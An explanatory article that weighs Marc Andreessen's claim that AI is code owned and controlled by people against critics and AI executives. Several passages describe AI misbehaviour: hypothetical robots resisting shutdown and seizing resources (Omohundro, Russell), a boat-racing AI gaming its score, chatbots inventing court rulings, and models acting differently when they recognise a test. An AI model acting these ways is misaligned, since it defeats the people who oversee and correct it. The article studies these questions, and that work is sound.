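# The claim that AI is just code, owned and controlled by people

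## What does the claim say, and what do its words mean?

The American investor Marc Andreessen described artificial intelligence (AI) as "math – code – computers", and as something "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people", in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published on his firm's website on 6 June 2023. His description is the best-known form of a claim that investors, executives and lobbyists have often made since: AI is ordinary software that its makers own and direct, so the fear that it might act against people is confused.

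Andreessen helped to write Mosaic, an early web browser, while he was at the University of Illinois, and then co-founded Netscape, which grew out of that work. Since 2009 he has been a partner in the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. In his 2011 essay "Why Software Is Eating the World", he predicted that software companies would take over large parts of the economy, and much of that came true. On the day his essay on AI came out, Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, noted that AI was core to many of the startups he invests in. A notice under the essay attributes its views to him and not to the firm, although the essay's last lines promise that "my firm and I" will stand behind the engineers who build AI.

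OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and by the spring of 2023 several well-known people were warning about what might come after it. In March Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on more powerful systems. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that a pause was too little, and that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that broke a ban. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Andreessen's essay links to all of this.

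Legislators had begun to take an interest too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged a Senate subcommittee in May to regulate the technology, and the European Union already had a draft AI Act, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. Andreessen gave this as a reason for writing. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, from late June 2023, he complained that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington and Brussels, and said demands for new laws had reached a point where he "couldn't just let that continue".

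He makes the claim more than once, in different words. Near the top of the essay, AI is "a computer program like any other", which people own and control "like any other technology". Later, in a longer sentence answering the fear that AI will decide to kill everyone, he adds that people also build it and use it. In the interview he says that AI "has what we design into it", which is a claim about how AI behaves and is stronger than saying it is "built by people". He argues from this that AI cannot want anything, but nobody can judge that argument before settling what the words mean.

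The sentence contains five claims, about what AI consists of and who builds, owns, uses and controls it. Repeating "people" makes them sound like a single claim, but the word refers to different groups. Engineers build an AI system, its owners are mostly shareholders, and its users are a large part of the public. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week. So the fact that "people" build AI doesn't show whether those who use it, or merely live alongside it, have any say over it.

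### What AI consists of, and who builds it

A program is a list of instructions for a computer. In a traditional program, a person chooses and writes every instruction. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, told *Fortune* readers that someone had to tell the machine "not merely what to do, but how", and that an ordinary program contained thousands of instructions. A payroll program still works this way. If it deducts too much tax, a programmer can look for the faulty line and correct it.

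A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It is also a program, but it consists mostly of numbers. The code that runs it is fairly short, and mainly makes the computer multiply the input by very large tables of these numbers, over and over. Andreessen told Stratechery much the same, that it is "lots of matrix multiplication" and that textbooks explain the rest. A product like ChatGPT is a model with other software around it, such as the chat window and the filters that block some requests.

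Training is the automatic process that sets the numbers. A separate program gives the model an example, such as a sentence with its last word missing, scores the model's prediction, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this over a huge amount of text until the outputs score well. Later rounds may use tasks instead, such as maths problems with known answers. People choose the examples and the scoring method, but not the numbers themselves.

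Those numbers are the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. A large model has many billions of them, stored as a file. Anyone who gets hold of the file can copy it, and can run the model if they have powerful enough computers. A company that wants to keep its model to itself therefore has to guard the weights above all.

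Andreessen is right that a model is mathematics and code running on chips, and some of the people he is arguing against worked out that mathematics. But the words "like any other" are doubtful. Unlike the results of a payroll program, most of what a model produces doesn't come from rules that somebody wrote. The word "built" needs similar care, because engineers build the training process, and that process produces the weights. A dog breeder makes a new breed in roughly the same way, by choosing the parents and keeping the puppies with the right traits, without writing any genes.

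### Who owns it, and who uses it

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download, run or alter it. Developers can instead keep the weights private and sell access, as OpenAI does with its flagship models. People often call open-weight models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) distinguishes the two terms because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code.

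A company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it cannot undo the release, because other people already have copies. The developer may still own the model, in the sense that its name is on the licence, while strangers run altered versions that the developer knows nothing about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability, and adds that their safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

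Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. He also writes that AI is "like air" and will be everywhere, and that stopping its spread might take a world government watching every computer. This fits oddly with "controlled by people" unless "people" means whoever holds a given copy, rather than the maker or the public. He accepts part of what follows from that, because the one risk he grants, of the five he discusses, is that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things.

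The word "used" was simpler to apply to AI in 2023, when most people thought of AI as a chatbot that answered a request and then waited for the next. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task. If someone asks it to find out why a website keeps crashing, the agent reads the logs, runs commands, edits the code and tests the repair, choosing each step based on the last. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say the important difference from earlier AI that produced text or pictures is that an agent can act directly on the systems it connects to. The person is still using the agent, but nobody may have approved or even seen a particular step.

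### Three meanings of "controlled"

Most of the reassurance in the claim comes from the word "controlled". Someone who fears that AI will misbehave takes no comfort from hearing that it consists of code and that a company owns it. "Controlled" has at least three meanings. Legal control is the right to decide what happens to a system, and it comes with ownership. Operational control is the ability to run, change, restrict or stop a system. Behavioural control is the ability to make a system do what its makers intend, including in situations they did not foresee.

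Suppose a woman owns a dog and pays a neighbour's son to walk it while she is at work. She has legal control, so she may sell the dog or give it away, and the boy may not. He has operational control during the walk because he holds the lead, and she could not stop the dog from her desk. Then a deer crosses the path and the boy shouts "sit". If the dog ignores him, nobody has behavioural control at that moment, even though the dog always sat when told to in the kitchen. The woman's ownership doesn't help then, but the lead can still hold the dog back if the boy keeps hold of it and is stronger than the dog.

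A company that sells access to a closed model has legal control of it. It also has a good deal of operational control, since the model runs on computers that the company owns or rents, and it can cut off a customer or withdraw the model. If the company publishes the weights, it gives up operational control of every copy that others download, but keeps whatever rights the licence reserves. Neither legal nor operational control guarantees behavioural control, because a model can do something nobody at the company wanted even when the company holds all the rights and can shut the model down.

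One kind of control can partly make up for the lack of another. If developers cannot fully predict what a model will do, they can still monitor it and shut it off. This works as long as someone is watching, notices trouble in time and can still act. Monitoring and intervening are harder with an agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour than with a chatbot that waits for each question, and a developer cannot do either for copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

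Andreessen does not specify which kind of control he means. Since he is answering the fear that AI will turn on people, an owner's rights are irrelevant. He needs to show that people have behavioural control, or operational control good enough to catch the failures. He comes closest to making that case in the Stratechery interview, where he says that engineers build any technology, test it, find the risks and work out how to contain them. That is a reasonable account of how engineering has usually gone, but finding out whether this method has worked on AI models requires examining the models.

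The literary scholar Alan Jacobs objects to this phrase in his annotations of Andreessen's essay. He points out that language models have generated fake court decisions and then firm assurances that they were real, though nobody designed them to do that. His example counts against behavioural control but not against legal or operational control, because the companies still owned those models and could have switched them off. Andreessen and Jacobs can therefore both be right if they mean different kinds of control.

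The claim that AI is just code, owned and controlled by people, resembles an older saying that computers only do what people tell them to do. In a story retold by IT Jungle (2014), IBM's salesmen told nervous customers in the 1950s that "computers can only do what we program them to do". Both sayings answer a fear of machines taking over by pointing to the humans behind them, and both came from people with a financial interest in the machines. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (Ensmenger, 2010) describes how IBM had been working since the early 1950s to reassure a public that was reading about "giant brains".

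## How does Andreessen argue that AI cannot want anything?

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen goes further than IBM's salesmen did and says that AI cannot want anything. If he is right, a machine will never decide to turn against people, however clever it becomes.

He makes the argument in a few paragraphs, under the heading "Will AI Kill Us All?". After tracing the fear to old stories, from Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films, he says that the idea of AI deciding to kill people is "a profound category error". A category error is the mistake of asking about one kind of thing a question that only makes sense for another kind, as if someone asked how much the number seven weighs. AI has not been through the "billions of years of evolution" that prepared animals to fight for survival, he says, and it has no goals "because it's not alive". Nor will it come alive,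 any more than a toaster will. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI is mathematics and code running on computers, so it is not alive.
2. Only living things, which evolution has shaped to compete for survival, have wants or goals.
3. So AI has no wants or goals.
4. A thing without wants or goals cannot decide to kill anyone.
5. So the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity is a category error.

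Andreessen's argument depends on the premises that only living things have goals and that a thing without goals cannot decide to kill, though he never states either outright. Few of the people he is arguing with think AI is alive, so he hardly needs to prove that it isn't. The idea of a program that one day develops "a mind of its own" comes from films. Researchers who fear AI mostly worry instead about a very capable system that pursues the goal it got from training by means that nobody wanted.

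### Does harm need wants?

A chess program is no more alive than a toaster, and as far as anyone can tell it feels nothing. To choose a move, a typical program lists the legal moves, works out the likely replies several turns ahead, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best score. If its opponent blocks one attack, it searches again and finds another. Its behaviour is goal-directed in the sense that it picks moves that lead towards checkmate and changes them when something gets in the way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in the 1970s that the best way to predict such a program's next move is to treat it as a player who wants to win. Treating it this way helps an opponent play against it, even though it is only code.

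When Andreessen writes that AI has no goals, he could mean that AI feels no desires, which is plausible, although some philosophers leave the question open. Or he could mean that nothing an AI does is directed at a goal, which is false even of chess programs. His points about life and evolution are at best a reason to doubt that AI feels anything. But a chess program wins games without feeling any desire to win, so people who want to know whether AI will harm them need to know how it will behave, whether or not it feels anything.

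Something can do harm without wanting to. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive. Code written by a person can also do harm this way. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He had misjudged how often it would copy itself, and it disabled thousands of machines.

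Andreessen has a reasonable answer to the chess example, which is that people gave the program its goal and it only plays chess. If AI "has what we design into it", as he told Stratechery, a sensible designer will get sensible behaviour. This argument is different from the one about life, and better. But it depends on whether engineers can specify the goals they intend and check which ones training has produced, and the fact that AI is code doesn't settle that.

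In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used a chess-playing robot to explain why a harmless goal might not be enough to make a machine safe. The robot cannot win at chess if it is switched off. If it plans well and considers every action it could take in the world, instead of only moves on the board, it will rate stopping someone from reaching the switch above letting them reach it. It will also rate acquiring more computers highly. It needs no survival instinct to do either. Real chess programs don't do this because they search only through chess moves. AI agents can take many more actions, so Omohundro's argument is at least a reasonable concern for them, though experiments are needed to show whether they behave this way.

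### What difference does evolution make?

Andreessen's phrase "math – code – computers" makes the fear of AI sound silly, but the same reasoning would imply that people cannot want anything. No molecule in a brain wants anything, and a chemist could describe every reaction there without mentioning a wish, yet people do want things. Andreessen could fairly reply that evolution arranged the chemistry in a brain but not the code in a model. His argument would then depend on evolution alone, and it would no longer matter that AI is mathematics.

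The point about evolution is stronger than his short treatment makes it look. People fight for status and territory because ancestors who did so tended to leave more children. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason only finds the means to ends that come from somewhere else. If he was right, then although people have both intelligence and a drive for status, greater intelligence would make a machine better at reaching its goals without giving it new ones, such as ruling people. Chess programs overtook the human champions long ago and have shown no sign of goals beyond chess. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, holds a related view. Anyone who predicts that AI will want to dominate for its own sake should explain where that desire would come from.

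Wanting might come from a few sources. Training resembles evolution in that it keeps whatever scores well, so if the tasks reward persisting and getting around obstacles, the model will tend to do both. Similarly, shepherds bred border collies from the dogs that herded best, and a border collie that has never met a sheep will often try to herd children. The comparison is limited because dogs had wants before anyone bred them. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of writing by people, who did evolve and who write a great deal about ambition, revenge and not wanting to die. Companies that sell agents deliberately train them to pursue goals, because an agent that gave up at the first error message would be useless.

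Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of AI, also thinks that intelligence brings no particular goals with it, but he finds this alarming because a machine wouldn't become kind just by becoming more intelligent, any more than it would become cruel. Andreessen therefore has a good case that AI won't crave power as some people do, but a much weaker case that it won't take power because power is useful for some other task.

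### The demand for a testable hypothesis

Andreessen also calls his opponents' position "non-scientific". He asks what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know a danger zone was getting close. He says they mostly answer, "You can't prove it won't happen!" He then turns to their motives and compares his opponents to a cult.

These are good questions, because nobody can test a prediction of human extinction by waiting to see, and a theory that fits every possible observation doesn't help people decide what to do. Some critics made the same complaint in 2025 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

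Andreessen's demand for a test is hard to reconcile with his charge that the fear of AI is a category error. No experiment could settle a category error, such as asking what the number seven weighs. If a test could bear on the fear, then the fear makes sense, even if it is wrong. Perhaps Andreessen means that the fear is either nonsense or an untested guess, and that his opponents may choose which. That would be consistent, but he would still have to address the versions of the fear that people can test.

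One simple test is to give a model a task, put a safeguard in the way, and see whether the model respects the safeguard or gets round it. Laboratories have run many experiments of this kind since 2023. They cannot show whether AI will kill everyone, but they can show whether a system with no evolved drives ever works against the people in charge of it, an idea Andreessen says makes no sense. His own view that "AI doesn't want" needs a test too, because it cannot be falsified if no behaviour by a machine would ever count as evidence that it had a goal.

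### Infinitely compassionate software

In his notes on the essay, Alan Jacobs mainly complains that Andreessen keeps changing his account of what AI is. On the first page, Andreessen describes it as a computer program like any other. Soon afterwards he says every child will have an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", with "the machine version of infinite love". A few pages later he says AI is mathematics and code and doesn't want anything. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. He brings up the chatbot that tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife, and guesses that Andreessen would dismiss the episode as a program processing language, even though Andreessen credits the machine with a virtue when it is kind.

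Andreessen may mean only that the tutor will behave as a compassionate person would, in which case he isn't contradicting himself. He links to a report that medical chatbots gave more empathetic answers than doctors did, and a program can produce kind words without feeling kind. But by the same reasoning, a program can behave cruelly without feeling cruel, so its lack of feelings doesn't protect anyone. If this is what he means, he can no longer argue that AI is safe because it wants nothing.

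Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still thinks Andreessen never seriously answers the question and only calls people names. That is a little harsh, since Andreessen's passage about evolution is a brief argument. Jacobs makes a stronger point when he notes that Andreessen treats "helpful" as perfectly clear but puts "harmful" in scare quotes. Later in the essay, Andreessen predicts that AI will be "the control layer for everything in the world", and that how people allow it to operate may matter more than anything ever has. These predictions seem to weaken his comparison of AI to a toaster.

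The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier in 2023, wrote a long reply to the essay. He called it obviously false that people completely control any system they build, and said that a programmer like Andreessen ought to know better. One of his examples was the Chernobyl nuclear power station, whose designers did not want it to melt down. The example counts against "controlled by people", because the reactor had owners, designers and operators, and none of them could stop it in time. It is a weaker analogy for an AI takeover, because a reactor can't adapt to get around attempts to shut it down. Patel adds that AI may become more powerful than any human. Andreessen would find that hard to dispute, since he expects AI to help cure all diseases and reach other stars.

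Andreessen permanently blocked Patel on Twitter after this criticism, according to *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The page connects the quarrel with the manifesto Andreessen published that October, not with the June essay. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, had more success questioning Andreessen, perhaps because he generally agrees with him about AI. Thompson pushed him to expand on a few of his arguments, but warned that some readers might not find the results fully satisfactory.

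In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply to Andreessen, a fellow venture investor agreed completely with the essay's list of benefits, including infinitely compassionate tutors, but disagreed with what came next. His firm was also investing in AI startups, so it would be hard to attribute his doubts to a dislike of technology.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

On 16 October 2023, Andreessen published a longer statement of belief, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. It has about 108 statements in 15 parts, by the count on Kris Yotam's wiki, and most of them begin with "We believe". *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, said that anyone could agree with parts of the manifesto but criticized its "absolutist framing" for leaving no room for disagreement.

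In the essay, Andreessen had written that people control AI, and in the manifesto he extends this to all machines. "All the machines work for us", he writes, and people "are, have been, and will always be the masters of technology". In support, he says that a victim mentality is a curse and that "we are not victims, we are conquerors". This gives no reason to think that a particular machine will do as its owner wishes, though it may be good advice about attitude. He also writes that humans are the apex predator and that "the lightning works for us". Lightning still kills some people every year, although people have certainly put electricity to work.

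The claims Andreessen does argue for in the manifesto are mostly economic. Competition pushes prices down, so the gains from an invention spread to the people who buy it. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to society. This is a serious reason to expect most people to gain from technology that works as intended. It doesn't apply to technology that fails to work as intended, because a buyer can't tell from a machine's low price what it will do in a situation its makers never thought of.

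Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine", his name for the combination of markets and technology, from the British philosopher Nick Land. It is an odd choice, because Land described technology and capital in the 1990s as a process that was escaping human control, and he expected nothing human to survive it. Andreessen says the machine serves us and "may be the most pro-human thing there is", but he doesn't explain what Land got wrong.

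Elsewhere in the manifesto he concedes more than he did in the essay. He calls it "undoubtedly true" that machines make decisions for people, but thinks the freedom that comes with material abundance more than makes up for it. That may be so for someone who lets a satnav choose the route. But a person who accepts a machine's decisions in exchange for being better off has given up some control, even if the exchange is worthwhile, and that is hard to reconcile with being the master of technology for ever.

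He also describes AI as "literally making sand think", a reference to the silicon in chips. In June he had dismissed the idea that AI might develop a mind of its own as superstition. The two views are consistent if a thing can think without wanting, as Hume would allow. But Andreessen also calls AI "a universal problem solver", and solving a problem means looking for steps that lead to a chosen result. A machine that does this for any problem behaves in a goal-directed way, as the chess program does, but over a far wider range. He never discusses how to ensure that it solves the problem its owner intended.

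### What has he said since?

Andreessen's firm, a16z, still promotes his 2023 position. In August 2025 it posted *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), a conversation in which he explains "why AI is best understood as code". On 1 January 2026 it reissued a discussion of the manifesto from October 2023, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. It has also reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which Andreessen calls fears of existential catastrophe misplaced.

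Andreessen's account of what AI can do has changed. In a spring 2026 interview on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, titled *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw*, he said that until the spring of 2025 a well-informed sceptic could still dismiss language models as "just pattern completion" that didn't really understand anything. He thinks reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, have since proved that view wrong. He counts four breakthroughs, all of which he says are now working: language models, reasoning, agents, and AI that improves itself.

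Self-improvement bears on Andreessen's question about danger zones. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Many of the people whom Andreessen calls a cult have treated self-improving AI as the main warning sign ever since. They may be wrong about where it leads, but they named the sign in advance, and Andreessen now says it has appeared and welcomes it as the reward for eighty years of research.

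He still thinks the field swings between "excessively utopian and excessively apocalyptic". But in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), the firm's summary of the same interview, he argues against both camps that 8 billion people are messy and that change will come more slowly than either side expects. This objection is milder than the one in the essay, because calling a forecast too fast assumes that it makes sense.

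In May 2026, Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI had already reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means the ability to do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Hale (2026) quoted him in a TechRadar headline: "We crossed that about 3 months ago". He was referring to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* noted that this was his own assessment and that he gave no scientific definition. He also returned to his image of sand, asking listeners to imagine "a form of alchemy that turns sand into thought", according to Calfkicker's *Billionaire AI Investor Struggles To Name Any Benefits Of AI*. He still presented AI as adding to people's abilities more than replacing them, according to a16z's summary of the episode, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan,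 2026).

None of this contradicts Andreessen's 2023 argument that AI is not alive, which never depended on how able AI was. But he no longer describes AI as an ordinary program. In June 2023 he called it a "technical development", and Fortune (2023) summed up his view as a powerful piece of technology that responds to prompts. In 2026 he told Latent Space that one of the biggest advances in software for decades was an agent made from a language model, some files, access to the computer's commands, and a timer. The timer starts the agent at set intervals, so nobody has to prompt it. Such agents can also rewrite and extend themselves, and he thinks they may change what people mean by software.

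## Which AI executives repeat the claim, and which reject it?

Andreessen invests in AI, but several people who build it or sell the chips it runs on have made similar claims. Some say that AI has no goals of its own, while others say that it has goals and its designers choose them. Others say that people ought to keep AI a tool, which is a proposal that someone could agree with while thinking that people are already losing control of it. A few executives reject the claim entirely, including some at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

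### A tool, not a creature

Sam Altman gave his version of the claim under oath to a Senate subcommittee, three weeks before Andreessen's essay. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old sentence in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs and said it was important to think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, "as a tool, not a creature", and that people had "a great deal of control" over it (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

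This is a narrower claim than Andreessen's. Altman was describing one model, which answered when somebody typed a question, and the control its users had. He promised nothing about later models, and he asked the government to consider licensing the most powerful ones. Gary Marcus, a psychologist testifying with him, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared most that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

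Christina Montgomery of IBM went further than Altman at the same hearing, saying that AI at its core is "just a tool" and that "these systems are within our control today". But Marcus told the senators that even the makers didn't entirely understand how the systems worked.

Outside the hearing, reporters asked Altman how soon AI might become self-aware. He called it very important "that we keep talking about this as a tool", because people are so tempted to treat it as a person, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*. This advice about how to talk guards against assuming that a chatbot has feelings because it writes like someone who does. But something can be both a tool and a creature, as a farmer's sheepdog is, and a sheepdog can still act against the farmer's wishes.

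Altman gave a reason for his view in September 2025, when Tucker Carlson asked him whether AI was alive. He said models do nothing until someone asks them to. That was a fair description of a chatbot, but by then OpenAI was also selling agents that kept working long after a single request.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team and later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, is about as unworried as Andreessen, but he tested his view by trying to get GPT-4 to kill everyone, as he described in his newsletter in late 2023. He gave the model a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, asked it to cut carbon emissions, and told it that people cause most of them. However he worded the request, GPT-4 never used the command, and instead suggested things like a publicity campaign.

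This is the sort of experiment Andreessen had asked his opponents for, and the result supported Ng's view. GPT-4 avoided one obviously terrible action, but this is weaker evidence of how it would act in harder cases, where the harmful step looks like a clever way to finish the job.

Ng says people don't need to fully control AI, and he doesn't claim that they do. He compares AI to aeroplanes, which have become very safe even though wind and pilot error mean that nobody fully controls them. Engineers made flying safer by studying crashes, so his comparison holds as long as the early failures of AI are small enough to learn from.

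### LeCun's machines with chosen goals

Yann LeCun has the most developed argument, and it starts from a disagreement with Andreessen, who says that AI cannot have goals. LeCun wants to build machines that have goals, and thinks people will be safe because engineers will choose those goals.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Forlini (2026) noted in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI. LeCun published his design in a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", and has since defended it in lectures and debates.

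LeCun begins by criticising language models, which write their answers roughly a word at a time and contain no written goal that an engineer could read or edit. In lectures in 2023, he argued that errors pile up from word to word. If each word has an independent 1% chance of sending the answer wrong, a 100-word answer stays right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). His slides described these models as not controllable. The chances aren't really independent, because a model can notice a mistake and go back, as reasoning models often do. But his point about the missing goal doesn't depend on this calculation.

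LeCun would replace the language model with a machine made of several parts. One part estimates the current situation. Another, the world model, predicts what each possible action would lead to. A third gives every predicted situation a cost, which is a number that is higher the worse the situation is. Before it acts, the machine searches for the series of actions with the lowest total:

total cost = cost of failing at the task + cost of breaking a guardrail

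The machine adds these up over all the steps it predicts. A guardrail is a penalty for something the machine must avoid in every task.

Suppose a household robot is chopping onions while a small child runs around the kitchen. Chopping at full speed takes two minutes, which carries a penalty of 2 points, but the world model predicts that the knife might hit the child, so the guardrail adds 1,000. Waiting for the child to leave takes ten minutes and carries a penalty of 10, so the robot waits. Nobody can change this with a clever prompt, because the guardrail is part of the calculation the robot does before it moves, not a behavior it learned in training.

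In LeCun's paper, engineers hard-wire the machine's basic costs, which it cannot change. Another part learns to predict future costs. He compares the hard-wired costs to pain and hunger, which evolution built into animals, and he expects the machines to have something like emotions because they will anticipate good and bad outcomes. He would leave out any drive to dominate, which he thinks people have because they are social animals. Engineers would start with machines about as smart as a rat, keep them confined, and correct the guardrails as faults appeared, much as they made jet engines reliable.

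The main objection is that the designers have to write down everything that matters, and a machine that searches well will find whatever they left out. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised this with LeCun in a 2019 Facebook argument. His example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it is most likely to succeed if it stops anyone who might switch it off. LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would build a robot with that goal and no safeguards. He said designers would add rules when they saw the need, as lawmakers do for people and companies.

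Even designers who are not foolish leave things out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives an example from his time at OpenAI in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In 2016, he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about an AI that had learned to play a boat-racing game with the goal of getting a high score. It drove in circles to hit a barrel worth a lot of points, crashing into walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. The AI pursued exactly the goal its designers had chosen, but they had wanted it to race. They could fix the score and try again, as LeCun would say, but that is harder when a machine can do serious damage the first time.

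The guardrails also depend on parts that nobody writes by hand. The kitchen robot's guardrail works only if the world model has learned through training to recognise a child and predict the path of the knife. If it mistakes the child for a large doll, the cost stays low and the robot keeps chopping. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, pointed out a related problem in 2023: LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to write costs that would make a very capable machine care about people.

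LeCun may well be right that it is better to put goals where engineers can read them, but his argument is about machines he hopes to build. He says the language models people use now lack the feature that is supposed to make his machines safe, so his design can't support Andreessen's statement that people already control AI.

### "Is a tool" and "should be a tool"

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, suggested in a 2024 TED talk that we think of AI as something like a new digital species. The next year he published an essay with nearly the opposite message, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (Suleyman, 2025), about AI that seems conscious but isn't. He asks developers for AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI" and never says that it feels shame or jealousy (quoted in Willison, 2025). He would have little reason to recommend this if AI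 could never seem like more than a tool.

In November 2025, Suleyman was still recommending controllable AI as a goal. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he announced that Microsoft would work towards "a subordinate, controllable AI", with limits on its autonomy and a focus on particular fields such as medicine. He acknowledged that nobody he had met, whether a developer or a safety researcher, had "a reassuring answer" to how to guarantee that such a system is safe.

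In September 2026, Suleyman wrote in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AIs have no "underlying motivations", are "internally hollow" and are designed to follow instructions. He added that for humanity to flourish, "that is how they must remain". The first statement is a description, and people can check whether AI is a tool by watching what it does. The second is a proposal. Whether AI should remain a tool depends on what people want, and anyone who thinks it should still needs a way to keep it one. Saying that AI must remain a tool doesn't show that it is one, and people probably make such rules because some cases already break them.

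Suleyman thinks Anthropic is giving up control of its AI. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which says that Claude's moral status and consciousness are deeply uncertain. Suleyman fears that a very capable model trained this way will act as though it had rights to defend, and that controlling it "may well be impossible". His worry is reasonable, but a model without consciousness might try just as hard to escape as a conscious one if it has learned to act like a captive, so what matters is how developers train it.

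He also concedes that controlling something more capable than all of humanity would be an immense challenge even without such training, and in his 2025 essay he admitted that developers who care less about safety may be able to move faster. His company, Microsoft, has commercial interests on both sides of the dispute. It is an investor in Anthropic, and Suleyman has said it wants to "eliminate" what it pays for Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*).

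### The makers who call it a creature

Jack Clark rejected the claim directly in a conference speech in Berkeley, which he published on 13 October 2025. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He recalled seeing shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find real creatures. He added that some people were spending enormous sums to persuade the public that AI is "just a machine, and machines are things we master". He did not name them, but Andreessen makes much the same claim about mastery in his manifesto.

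Clark is frightened because developers can't fully explain or predict what their models do. He told the audience that his argument doesn't depend on AI being self-aware. The technology, he said, is "more akin to something grown than something made", because developers set up the right conditions and get something more complicated than they could have designed. Amodei had used the same comparison that April in his essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", where he credited it to another co-founder, Chris Olah, and likened training to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria.

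"Grown" fairly describes what training does, but "creature" is a stronger claim, because people also grow things that have no plans, such as crystals. Clark's evidence for "creature" was that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, sometimes acted as though it was aware of being a tool. He compared this to a hammer coming off the production line and saying that it is a hammer.

Suleyman's best argument here is that a model trained on a lot of text about AI, and about itself, will talk about being an AI, so its talk isn't evidence of an inner life. Clark could accept that, because he says it makes no difference to him if the model is only playing a part. It does matter if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the test then predicts its behaviour elsewhere less reliably.

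Clark had made a plainer comparison in April 2025, after Google DeepMind published a paper on the risks of advanced AI. In a passage Willison quoted, Clark imagines Ford announcing that it can't rule out its cars deciding to run over crowds, and calling this a long-term research challenge. Ordinary manufacturers don't talk about their products this way, so either AI is unlike other products or AI companies have an unusual reason for doing so.

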